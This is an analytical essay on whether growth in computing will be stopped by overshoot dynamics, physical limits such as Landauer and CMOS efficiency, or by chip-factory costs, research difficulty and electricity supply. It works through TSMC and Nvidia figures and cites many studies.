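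*Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) describes how the model's standard run, in which historical trends continue without any change of policy, leads to collapse. As resources become scarce, industry has to devote more of its capital to extracting them, which leaves less for farming, public services and new investment. All three decline, and then the population does too.

Adding resources only changes the cause of the collapse. As in the chromium example, exponential growth soon uses up the extra stock, and in the meantime industry pollutes more. Four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model show how each solution can bring the next limit closer.

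| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical trends continue | Collapse from depleted resources |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline from the rising cost of technology, but no collapse |
| Stabilized world | The same technology, with smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off |

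Economists criticised the model immediately. William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that it produced measurements without data. In the same year, Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex argued that a few pessimistic assumptions determined the results, and that the model made too little allowance for people's ability to overcome limits through invention. Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow pointed out that it had no price mechanism, and so left out the response to scarcity that Julian Simon emphasised. Allen Kneese and Ronald Riker told the US Congress that in the model, population, capital and pollution grew exponentially while technology advanced only in occasional steps.

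Herrington replies that several scenarios made very optimistic assumptions about technology and still ended in decline. This only partly answers the critics, because the outcome depends heavily on the rate of technical progress. In the comprehensive technology scenario, progress of 4 percent a year turned the collapse into a milder decline. Herrington considers that rate highly optimistic for the world economy. The price-performance of AI chips has recently improved much faster, but that is weak evidence of how fast an economy can cut its metal use or pollution.

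Defenders of the model also point out that most of its runs end in collapse under many different assumptions. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) notes this too, but doubts that the model's long-term predictions are robust. The runs all use the same equations, so they don't confirm one another. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) goes further, arguing that the design of the scenarios makes every path that depends on growth end in collapse.

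Graham Turner compared the scenarios with later data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time found that the standard run fitted better than two alternatives, one with more technology and one with a stabilized world. Herrington used the 2004 version of the model and ten variables, and counted how often each scenario came closest, allowing ties. The counts were seven for comprehensive technology, six for business as usual 2, four for business as usual and three for the stabilized world. For two variables, no scenario fitted well enough to count. The scenarios barely differ before about 2020, so a good fit up to then shows that World3 reproduced the growth but provides little evidence about the collapse.

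Nebel and colleagues instead adjusted 35 of the model's constants to fit about 50 years of data. This reduced the average error by 18 percent and produced a collapse between 2024 and 2030, caused by depleted resources. Some of the new constants make no physical sense. The share of working-age people in the labour force, for example, rose from 75 to 102 percent. The model's error for human welfare doubled. Nebel and colleagues caution readers not to rely on the timing of the peak, because resources and pollution are the hardest parts to compare with data. They also advise against drawing conclusions from the path after the peak, since a collapse would change the social and economic relationships that the model holds constant.

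### What computing could use up

Computing could crash as the reindeer did only if its growth consumed something that it needs and that recovers slowly. Making chips doesn't use up the knowledge of how to make them, and often adds to it, because engineers learn what causes defects. In World3, extraction gets harder as the good ore runs out, but making more of today's chips doesn't make them harder to make. Designing the next generation may well become harder, which would slow progress without reversing it. Some skills depend on experienced staff and would fade if factories stayed closed for years, which would prolong a collapse that something else had started.

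Capital is a better candidate. Companies spend money on factories and data centres years before they know what customers will pay for the output. If income is lower than expected, investors lose part of their savings and hesitate to lend the rest. Companies that spend more than they earn depend on new money as predators depend on prey, and they have to shrink when it runs short.

Cheap electricity can also run short. The first data centres can use spare capacity in existing power stations and grids, while later ones have to wait for new plants or pay more. But using electricity today doesn't reduce what a power station can generate tomorrow, so a power shortage alone leads to a plateau. Growth overshoots if companies have already bought more chips than they can power.

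Confidence can disappear fastest of all, even without a physical shortage. An industry that has borrowed heavily might survive for years and then fail in one bad season because of a war or a rise in interest rates. Observers would then disagree about whether the debt or the shock was to blame, much as they disagree about the cause of the reindeer collapse on St Matthew Island.

A severe crash would affect some measures of computing much more than others. Spending on new chips could fall by 90 percent within a year, but the chips already in service would keep working. Suppose that each chip lasts five years and that installed computing has been tripling every year, so most of it is less than a year old. If all purchases stopped and did not resume, less than 1 percent of installed computing would disappear in the first year, and only about a third by the end of the fourth. The rest would go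 in the fifth year.

Transistor density wouldn't fall as long as the best factories stayed open, and price-performance might even improve as sellers cut prices to clear their stock. Chip markets have long alternated between glut and shortage, most recently with the memory shortage of 2026, while transistor counts kept rising.

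## The case that physics sets a ceiling

The logistic and overshoot arguments both require an estimate of the ceiling, which can be made from physics without looking at the growth curve. Atoms have a fixed size, no signal travels faster than light, and erasing information gives off heat. Physicists and engineers have derived many limits from such facts. At past rates of improvement, computers would reach the nearest limit in about two decades and the most distant in about six centuries.

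### The ultimate limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that the laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. The computer can move it to another bit without erasing it, but if it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat.

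The limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, but a NOT gate loses none because its input can be worked out from its output.

Energy also limits speed. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann proposed such a limit based on quantum mechanics, but critics objected that it misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd instead used a later theorem by Margolus and Levitin. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each then runs proportionally slower.

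Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer that uses all the energy in its mass, mc² or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Such a computer would resemble a billion-degree plasma, and correcting even very few errors would require about as much power as the Sun gives off. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus could reach about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

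In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) estimated the most a civilisation could ever compute. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light from sufficiently distant matter will never reach us. They calculated that a civilisation could gather at most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules in one place. Dividing this by Landauer's minimum energy per bit, at the lowest temperature such a universe allows, gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. They concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years.

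### What limits a transistor

In *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003) studied a much nearer limit using a simple model of a switch. An electron sits in one of two wells separated by an energy barrier, and its position represents a 0 or a 1. The switch fails if the electron changes wells by itself.

Heat can push the electron over a barrier of height E with probability e^(−E/kT). At E = kT ln 2, Landauer's minimum, this probability is one half, so the electron's position can't distinguish a 0 from a 1. The electron can also tunnel through the barrier, which matters when the barrier is only a few nanometres thick. Switches smaller than about 5 nm need a higher barrier to compensate, so each operation uses more energy. Zhirnov and colleagues put the smallest possible switch at about 1 nm.

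Reliable computing requires a much higher energy barrier than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 gigahertz. If a tenth of the transistors switched in each clock cycle, and each switch were one opportunity for a thermal error, a barrier of 50 kT would allow an error about every six minutes, and one of 60 kT about every three months. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about 100 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 144 times Landauer's minimum. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so they could run below that practical minimum.

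Zhirnov and colleagues expected heat removal to be the most important limit. Switches packed as tightly as possible and running at full speed would give off 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimetre. The Sun's surface emits about 6,000 watts per square centimetre, and known cooling methods can remove several hundred. Refrigerating the chip would use more energy than it saved. Designers would therefore have to choose between more switches and faster ones. They had to make that choice within a few years, when Dennard scaling failed and clock speeds levelled off.

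Atomic size leaves more room for growth. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate that transistors on the H100 are about 100 nm apart on average, and estimate that the narrowest possible transistor is between 2.5 and 15 nm wide. Packing transistors of those widths edge to edge would raise density by a factor of 44 to 1,600, or 5 to 11 doublings. A single layer could never reach these densities because wires and other parts also need space, but engineers can stack layers.

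### Wires and memory

Transistors are useful only if they can exchange data, and the wires connecting them don't improve as transistors do. A thinner wire has more resistance, while a thicker one takes up more space and interacts more with its neighbours. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that since about 2000 wires have caused more delay than the logic gates they connect. A signal can no longer cross a large chip in one clock cycle.

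The speed of signals also limits how much parallel computing can speed up a task. In t steps, a signal in a flat chip can reach a number of processors proportional to t². Each of them can perform at most t steps, so together they do work proportional to at most t³. A task that takes a single processor T steps therefore needs time at least proportional to the cube root of T on a flat chip, however many processors it has. In three dimensions, the minimum is the fourth root. Ignoring constant factors, a task of 10¹² steps would need at least 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block. Markov credits this result to Fisher (1988) and considers it one of the few limits close enough to matter in practice.

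Moving data also uses more energy than calculating with it. In Ho and colleagues' figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Sending one bit across a chip takes 600, and reading one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it, so chip designers try to use each number many times before replacing it.

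### From a limit to a forecast

To turn a limit into a date, first divide the limit by the current level. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is the number of doublings left, and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the number of years:

years left = log₂(limit / current level) × doubling time

This assumes that growth continues at full speed until it reaches the limit. If growth slows on the way, as on a logistic curve, the limit takes longer to reach but the slowdown starts earlier.

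Ho and colleagues provide the best-explained limit to use in this formula. They estimate how many operations per joule chips could eventually perform with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy of one transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. In the model, each switch charges one wire of length L. C is the wire's capacitance per metre, the electric charge each metre holds per volt, and V is the voltage.

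| Quantity | Range for an ideal chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's minimum plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch; control circuits add more |
| Capacitance, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre | From today's value to a tenfold improvement |
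| Wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing between transistors |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 volts today; at very low voltages, leakage and errors cancel the savings |

If every range is set to its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, switching and wiring each take about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges many times, and the geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. This is lower than the midpoint figure because a high energy for either switching or wiring makes the total high, even when the other is low.

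The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule with 16-bit numbers. To convert their 4-bit ceiling to 16-bit arithmetic, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The 16-bit ceiling is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 doublings.

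The estimate's standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of 5.4 to 10 doublings. GPU efficiency had been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, counting from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate in about 2043 and the ends of the range in about 2037 and 2049.

The ranges are mostly informed guesses, and the range for switches per operation alone spans a factor of 100. The model also leaves out the long wires to external memory, so programs that move a lot of data would reach their limit sooner. Still, the estimate is much more useful than a ceiling taken from a fitted curve, because engineers can dispute each number separately.

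### How much of the room newer chips have used

Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, seems to have used up half of these doublings if its 4-bit operations are compared with the H100's 16-bit ones. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 4-bit numbers, and its performance projections are based on 1,800 watts per chip. That works out to 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, almost 14 times the H100's 16-bit figure, or 3.8 doublings.

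Most of that gain comes from using lower-precision numbers. The table compares the chips at equal precision, in trillions of operations per joule. It applies Ho and colleagues' rule to the ceiling and leaves out the higher "sparse" speeds that Nvidia advertises for calculations where the chip can skip zeros.

| Precision | Estimated ceiling | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Improvement left after Rubin |
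|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 290 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 130-fold, or 7.0 doublings |
| 8-bit | 1,200 | 2.8 | 9.7 | 120-fold, or 6.9 doublings |
| 4-bit | 4,700 | Not built in | 19 | 240-fold, or 7.9 doublings |

In four years, chips have moved only 0.6 of a doubling closer to the ceiling at 16 bits and 1.8 doublings closer at 8 bits. Rubin is about as far below the ceiling at 4 bits as the H100 was at 16 bits. Halving the precision from 8 to 4 bits doubled Rubin's speed, but Ho and colleagues' rule would allow it to quadruple.

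These are peak speeds, and the power figure is uncertain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives a range of 1,800 to 2,300 watts for Rubin, and the higher figure would leave 28 percent more room in every row. Sharma also finds that Rubin is no more efficient than its predecessor, Blackwell, but uses a Blackwell speed of about 40 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* implies about 10 × 10¹⁵. If Blackwell runs at that lower speed and draws about 1,000 watts, Rubin is almost twice as efficient.

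The gains from lower precision are limited, as were the gains from eliminating the wasted chip area that Moore identified in 1975. Designers can halve the number of bits only twice more, from 4 to 2 and from 2 to 1. But useful output can grow faster than arithmetic. Nvidia projects that, for one model, a rack of Rubin chips will produce up to ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that language models generate) per megawatt as a Blackwell rack. Faster memory and better connections between chips could explain some of the difference.

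Numerical precision also matters when reading other estimates of the limit. In *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) put the minimum for CMOS at about 100 femtojoules per operation, citing Ho and colleagues among others. But Rubin already uses about 51 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the minimum is 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits.

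### Near limits and distant limits

Landauer's limit leaves far more room for improvement than the CMOS estimate. If a 4-bit operation required 30 bit erasures, each at Landauer's minimum, a joule would be enough for about 10¹⁹ operations, 600,000 times as many as Rubin performs per joule. The size of the gap depends on what one counts as necessary. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts today's logic gates at 10³ to 10⁶ times Landauer's minimum per switch, but AI hardware as a whole at 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the thermodynamic minimum. The larger gap includes the roughly 10¹² arithmetic operations performed for each token.

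The next table applies the forecasting formula to several limits. They concern different quantities, so only the numbers of doublings and years are comparable.

| Limit | Starting point | Doublings left | Doubling time | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate for CMOS | Rubin, 4-bit operations per joule | 7.9 | 2.7 years | 21 |
| Landauer, with 30 erasures per operation | Rubin, 4-bit operations per joule | 19 | 2.7 years | 52 |
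| Lloyd, ordinary matter | 10¹⁰ operations per second in 2000 | 100 | 2 years | 200 |
| Lloyd, all mass used as energy | 10¹⁰ operations per second in 2000 | 135 | 2 years | 270 (Lloyd's own figure is 250) |
| Krauss and Starkman | A single bit | 399 | 18 months | 600 |

The distant limits are almost useless for predicting the next decade. If Krauss and Starkman's total were too high by a factor of a million, their date would come only 30 years earlier. Computing could also stop improving tomorrow for some other reason, well before reaching these limits. The limits do rule out the most extreme forecasts. Kurzweil's long-range forecasts pass 10⁵⁰ operations per second, a rate at which a one-kilogram computer would have to turn about a fifth of its mass into energy for computing.

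The CMOS limit is near enough to matter, but it applies to only one technology, so reaching it would end growth only if no replacement were ready. Ho and colleagues exclude analogue circuits, light-based connections, carbon nanotubes, chips that calculate inside their memory, and circuits that recycle their energy. Some of these exist, but so far they have no great lead over conventional chips. In Katti and colleagues' comparison, IBM's analogue research chip HERMES performs between 2.5 and 9.8 trillion operations per joule, depending on its precision, while the H100 performs 5.65 trillion at its advertised sparse speed.

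### Markov's objection

Markov reviewed limits on manufacturing, energy, space and algorithms, and concluded that many are either too distant to matter or possible to work around. For example, by a standard rule of optics, light with a wavelength of 193 nm shouldn't be able to print circuit features much smaller than 69 nm on silicon, but manufacturers used it for several generations of chips with smaller features. They distorted the printing masks so that the blurred image came out in the right shape, and they adjusted the angle of the light. Later they also split dense patterns into several exposures, which works because the rule limits how close together lines can be in a single exposure.

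The insulating layer in transistors became only a few atoms thick, so current leaked through it, and a few missing atoms could change how a transistor behaved. Engineers responded by raising the channel into a fin and wrapping the controlling gate around it, which allowed a thicker insulating layer.

These cases show that a limit holds only if its assumptions do, but engineers may not always find a way around it. Markov also notes that the industry's official roadmap once expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz, while heat kept them at 3 to 4. Anyone relying on Markov's argument should therefore be able to name the assumption that a new technology would remove, and check whether removing it would improve the quantity they care about.

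### Reversible computing

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done in reversible steps, which calls into question the energy limit's assumption that computers have to discard information. The Toffoli gate, for example, is a reversible gate with three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and because the gate keeps those two, it can also run backwards.

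An ordinary chip turns the energy stored on its wires and transistors into heat whenever a value changes. A reversible chip uses a power supply whose voltage rises and falls, so that energy flows into the circuit in the first half of each cycle and most of it returns in the second. *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (2025) estimates that this could cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 1,000. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that reversible gates have no fundamental minimum energy use.

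*RENESIS* (2026) explains that the charge can flow back only if the circuit undoes its calculation, which takes extra wires and gates. The circuit also loses energy roughly in proportion to its speed, so halving the loss means running at about half the speed. The method therefore suits repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy.

The power supply is another obstacle because it needs a component, such as an inductor (a coil that stores energy), that doesn't shrink as transistors do. According to *ZettaLith* (2025), a resonator designed by the British start-up Vaire Computing is 34 micrometres across. About 90,000 transistors would fit in the same area at the H100's average density.

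Markov was sceptical in 2014, partly because wires and the amplifiers along them account for 30 to 60 percent of a conventional chip's energy. A design that recycled energy only in its logic gates could therefore save at most 40 to 70 percent. Circuits that also recover the charge on their wires could save more. Zhirnov and colleagues' limit, which assumes that every switch turns its energy into heat, raised similar questions. In *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata*, Lent, Liu and Lu (2006) examined how the heat from a proposed molecular circuit depends on how it is clocked, and argued that charge-based devices remain worth pursuing. Zhirnov and Cavin replied in *Comment and Reply 2007* that they had never claimed otherwise, and that charge, spin and light all face similar limits.

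Reversible computing is still experimental. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, recommended it in 1984, and about a dozen research programmes have since made test chips. Vaire reported energy savings of 50 percent in initial tests (Kahn, 2025, *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI*). In August 2025 its Ice River chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. A 30 percent saving equals about half a doubling of energy efficiency, whereas the factor of 10 to 1,000 would equal between 3 and 10 doublings.

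Vaire's first chip focused on the power supply. Hannah Earley, the company's technology chief, told eeNews Europe that the logic was deliberately simple and that the second chip would aim for competitive speed, power and size (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*). Peddie (2026), in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still describes the company's chips as a proof of concept. On its *Whitepapers* page, as of 2026, Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible within 15 years. That would be by 2041, shortly before ordinary chips would reach Ho and colleagues' central estimate if the chips kept improving at their past rate.

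## The case that cost and materials will stop growth before physics does

Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips have about two decades of efficiency gains left before they reach physical limits, but money could run out sooner. In *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law*, Rupp and Selberherr (2010) thought the industry might soon lose its ability to pay whatever the next generation of chips cost. They compared this to the loss of an earlier source of growth, circuit cleverness, which Moore had found to be nearly exhausted in 1975. Transistor counts would then rise more slowly, and chipmakers would take some years longer to reach the physical barrier.

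### What a factory costs

Under Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This becomes a limit only if chip sales grow more slowly than factory costs. In 2003, *Why Quantum Information Processing* assumed that factory costs doubled with every generation of chips, while the chip market doubled about every five years. If a generation lasts three years, the cost of one factory as a share of the market doubles every 1/(1/3 − 1/5) = 7.5 years. If factory costs double every four years, as in Rock's law, the share doubles every 20 years, and if they double every six years, it falls.

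The same paper forecast that a factory might cost $40 billion by 2010, about a tenth of the annual chip market. In 2009 the chipmaker Globalfoundries was building a 32 nm factory in New York with a $4.2 billion budget (HPCwire, 2009). By 2015 the most expensive plants cost about $14 billion. These comparisons are rough because factories differ in size.

The industry analyst Bajarin (2026) avoids this problem in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* by estimating the cost of a fixed capacity, 50,000 wafers a month. A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. In Bajarin's model, that capacity cost about $16 billion at the 5 nm node, which entered production in 2020, and $28–30 billion at 2 nm, which followed in late 2025. At that rate, the cost doubles roughly every six years, more slowly than Rock's law predicts.

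Much of the money goes on machines. In 1957, workers painted wax masks onto silicon with camel-hair brushes that cost 10 cents each. The machines that now print the finest patterns, using extreme ultraviolet light, cost more than $100 million. Factories could reuse 60 to 70 percent of their equipment at the last major transition, according to Bajarin, but can reuse much less at the newest nodes because the transistors and their power supply have a new design.

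A costly factory can still make cheap transistors if it makes enough of them. *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, a text from the late 1990s, described factory prices doubling every three years while the cost per transistor fell because volumes were enormous. Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) made the same point. A $29 billion factory that runs at 50,000 wafers a month for five years produces 3 million wafers, which adds about $9,700 to the cost of each. If the factory runs half empty, it adds about $19,300. Expensive factories therefore make the industry more dependent on steady demand.

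### Whether the market can still pay

The best current test is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design and earned about 70 percent of that business's revenue in mid-2025. TSMC gave a capital budget of $60–64 billion for 2026 in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It also raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Chief executive C.C. Wei said the extra money would probably build four or more factories, some of them for packaging. They would average at most $25 billion each, which is broadly consistent with Bajarin's model.

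TSMC's revenue has grown faster than the cost of a factory. Its quarterly results and fourth-quarter forecast imply sales of about $176 billion in 2026, so a $29 billion factory costs about a sixth of a year's revenue. In 2020, when revenue was about $45 billion, a $16 billion factory cost more than a third. The company made a record profit in the third quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, 2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, fell from 67.7 to 66.4 percent because of the move to 2 nm.

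Earlier economic forecasts underestimated what the market would pay. Evertiq's *Is Moore's Law becoming academic?* (2009) reported that the research firm iSuppli expected manufacturing tools to become too expensive for volume production at nodes below about 20 nm. TSMC now earns 79 percent of its wafer revenue from nodes at 7 nm and below. Markov observed in 2014 that near-term limits always come down to costs and capital, and that people explain them away by pointing to new markets and a growing world economy.

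AI is the newest market for chips, and the leading edge now depends on it heavily. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's third-quarter revenue, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call. TSMC says rising component prices, which in 2026 include memory, are hurting demand for consumer electronics. Bajarin thinks that without AI, chipmakers would have struggled to justify each new node and might have paused. Rupp and Selberherr's limit could therefore return quickly if AI companies stopped raising their spending.

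TSMC already delays adopting some equipment because of its cost. It plans to adopt High-NA lithography machines, the next generation, only in 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

### The growing research effort

Even if factories remain affordable, each generation takes more work to invent. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

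growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so a pay rise doesn't count as extra research. Since the yearly percentage increase in transistors stayed about the same, research productivity must have fallen to about one eighteenth of its earlier level.

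The number of researchers needed for each doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7 percent a year. With a doubling every two years, each one needed about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

This gives an estimate of what would happen if the number of researchers stopped growing. If difficulty kept rising at the same rate and progress were proportional to the number of researchers, each doubling would take 14 percent longer than the last. Starting from a doubling time of two years, the industry would complete four doublings in the next ten years instead of five, and fewer than seven in twenty years instead of ten. Progress would slow but never stop, and unlike a logistic curve, it would have no ceiling.

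Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether the decline should surprise anyone. After 25 doublings since the early 1970s, the next one adds more than 30 million times as much density as the first did, so the post's figure of about 25 times as many researchers looks small by comparison. This is a fair criticism of treating exponential growth as normal, but a forecast that the growth will continue still depends on a growing research effort.

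AI might supply that effort. An extra 7 percent a year is small compared with the growth of AI itself. The capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page in November 2026. If agents could do the work of chip researchers, a small share of that capacity could more than offset the rising difficulty. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) lists research automation among the most credible reasons current trends might change.

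But a larger research staff can't speed up every step. Wei estimates that it takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, the successor to 2 nm, build the capacity and reach high volume, and says there are "no shortcuts". Engineers have to make test wafers, measure them and change the process, and how long this takes depends partly on the machines and materials. If AI eliminated half of the schedule and left the other half unchanged, development would be only twice as fast.

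### Cost per transistor

Moore's original argument was about the cheapest way to make a component, so a rising cost per transistor would end Moore's law in its 1965 sense even if density kept growing. If the share of working chips stays the same, the change from one node to the next is

new cost / old cost = (1 + rise in wafer price) / (1 + rise in density)

The 2 nm node may be the first where this ratio is clearly above 1. EE Times' *TSMC Price Hikes End the Era of Cheap Transistors* (2025) put a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer at $30,000 or more, a rise of 50 percent. PhoneArena described a later report that put the rise at only 10 to 20 percent. The table uses an assumed density increase of 15 to 20 percent. For comparison, TSMC expects density to increase by close to 20 percent at the next step, from 2 nm to A14.

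| Rise in wafer price | Cost per transistor if density rises 15% | Cost per transistor if density rises 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Up 30% | Up 25% |
| 20% | Up 4% | Unchanged |
| 10% | Down 4% | Down 8% |

The two reports may agree on the 2 nm price. PhoneArena cites one account that 3 nm wafers already cost $25,000 to $27,000, which would make $30,000 a rise of 11 to 20 percent. If that account is right, 3 nm wafers became more expensive after their launch with no gain in density, and the increase came earlier than EE Times assumed.

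All of these prices come from press reports, and TSMC doesn't comment on them. Large customers such as Apple probably pay less, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*. S&P Global (2026) reported that TSMC's average wafer price in the second quarter of 2026 was lower than analysts expected, but 2 nm contributed only 3 percent of wafer revenue that quarter.

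TSMC's prices also include a gross margin of about 66 percent, so manufacturing costs take up only about a third of its revenue. It could halve its prices and still cover those costs, so strong competition could make transistors cheaper without any technical advance. Bajarin's model estimates the manufacturing cost itself, which for a large AI chip rises from about $5.40 per billion transistors at 5 nm to about $11 at A16, a 1.6 nm version of the 2 nm technology. Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the amount, and gives a range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens.

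The longer record of rumoured prices suggests a gradual change. In Tom's Hardware's list, the price of a wafer rose only from $2,000 for the 90 nm node in 2004 to $3,000 for 28 nm in 2014, so almost every gain in density made transistors cheaper. Between 2014 and 2025 the price of a leading wafer rose tenfold, so density had to rise tenfold just to keep the cost per transistor constant.

People have also announced the end of cheaper transistors before. EE Times called 2 nm the first major transition at which the cost per transistor would rise. But Or-Bach (2012) had already argued in the same publication, in *Is the cost reduction associated with IC scaling over?*, that smaller dimensions no longer lowered the average cost. Bajarin thinks costs levelled off and only recently began to rise.

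Density kept growing because customers pay for more than transistor count. TSMC says A14 chips will use 25 to 30 percent less power than 2 nm chips at the same speed, which matters to a data centre with a fixed electricity supply. AI chip makers can also absorb the extra cost. Bajarin puts gross margins on GPUs in the mid-70s percent, so manufacturing costs about a quarter of the selling price. Even if wafers accounted for all of that quarter, a 30 percent rise in their cost would add less than 8 percent to the product's price.

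Cheaper products have less room to absorb rising costs. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of $725 million to develop a 2 nm chip, although this probably covers a whole family of chips. That works out to about $7 per phone across 100 million phones, but $725 per device across a million specialised devices. Rising costs therefore push the smallest markets off the newest node first, and the remaining customers have to pay for the factories.

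### Electricity

Cost and efficiency limit different things. The total speed of the world's computers equals the power they use multiplied by the operations they perform per joule. An efficiency ceiling, such as Ho and colleagues' estimate for CMOS, affects only the second factor. Companies can keep adding computing capacity after chips stop becoming more efficient, if they can get more electricity.

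Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If efficiency keeps rising at its past rate of 29 percent a year, that growth doubles the power needed each year. Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* starts from about 5 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts) for US AI data centres. The whole country uses nearly 500 GW on average. Yearly doubling would bring AI to that total in less than seven years, so growth in power has to slow well before then. Lower-precision arithmetic can delay the slowdown only briefly.

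Power stations and grid connections take years to build, so local shortages should come much sooner. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether the computing used to train the largest AI models could keep growing fourfold a year. For comparison, mobile phone adoption doubled yearly at its fastest, and solar installations grew 1.5-fold. The report considered power, chip production, training data and the "latency wall", the unavoidable delays in passing data through a computation. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, would probably be feasible by 2030.

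Such a run would use roughly 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or nearly 6 GW for six months, at the 2.2 × 10¹² operations per joule that Nvidia's Rubin chip reaches with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, it would need roughly 1.3 GW. Real training runs need more power because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and also need cooling.

Epoch AI's estimates of demand and supply overlap, but not comfortably:

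| Estimate for 2030 | Power |
|---|---|
| Supply for a training run at one location | 1–5 GW |
| Supply for a run spread over several regions | 2–45 GW |
| Demand from the largest training runs, in later work with the power industry's research institute EPRI | 4–16 GW |
| Demand from the leading AI supercomputer, if trends continue | 9 GW |

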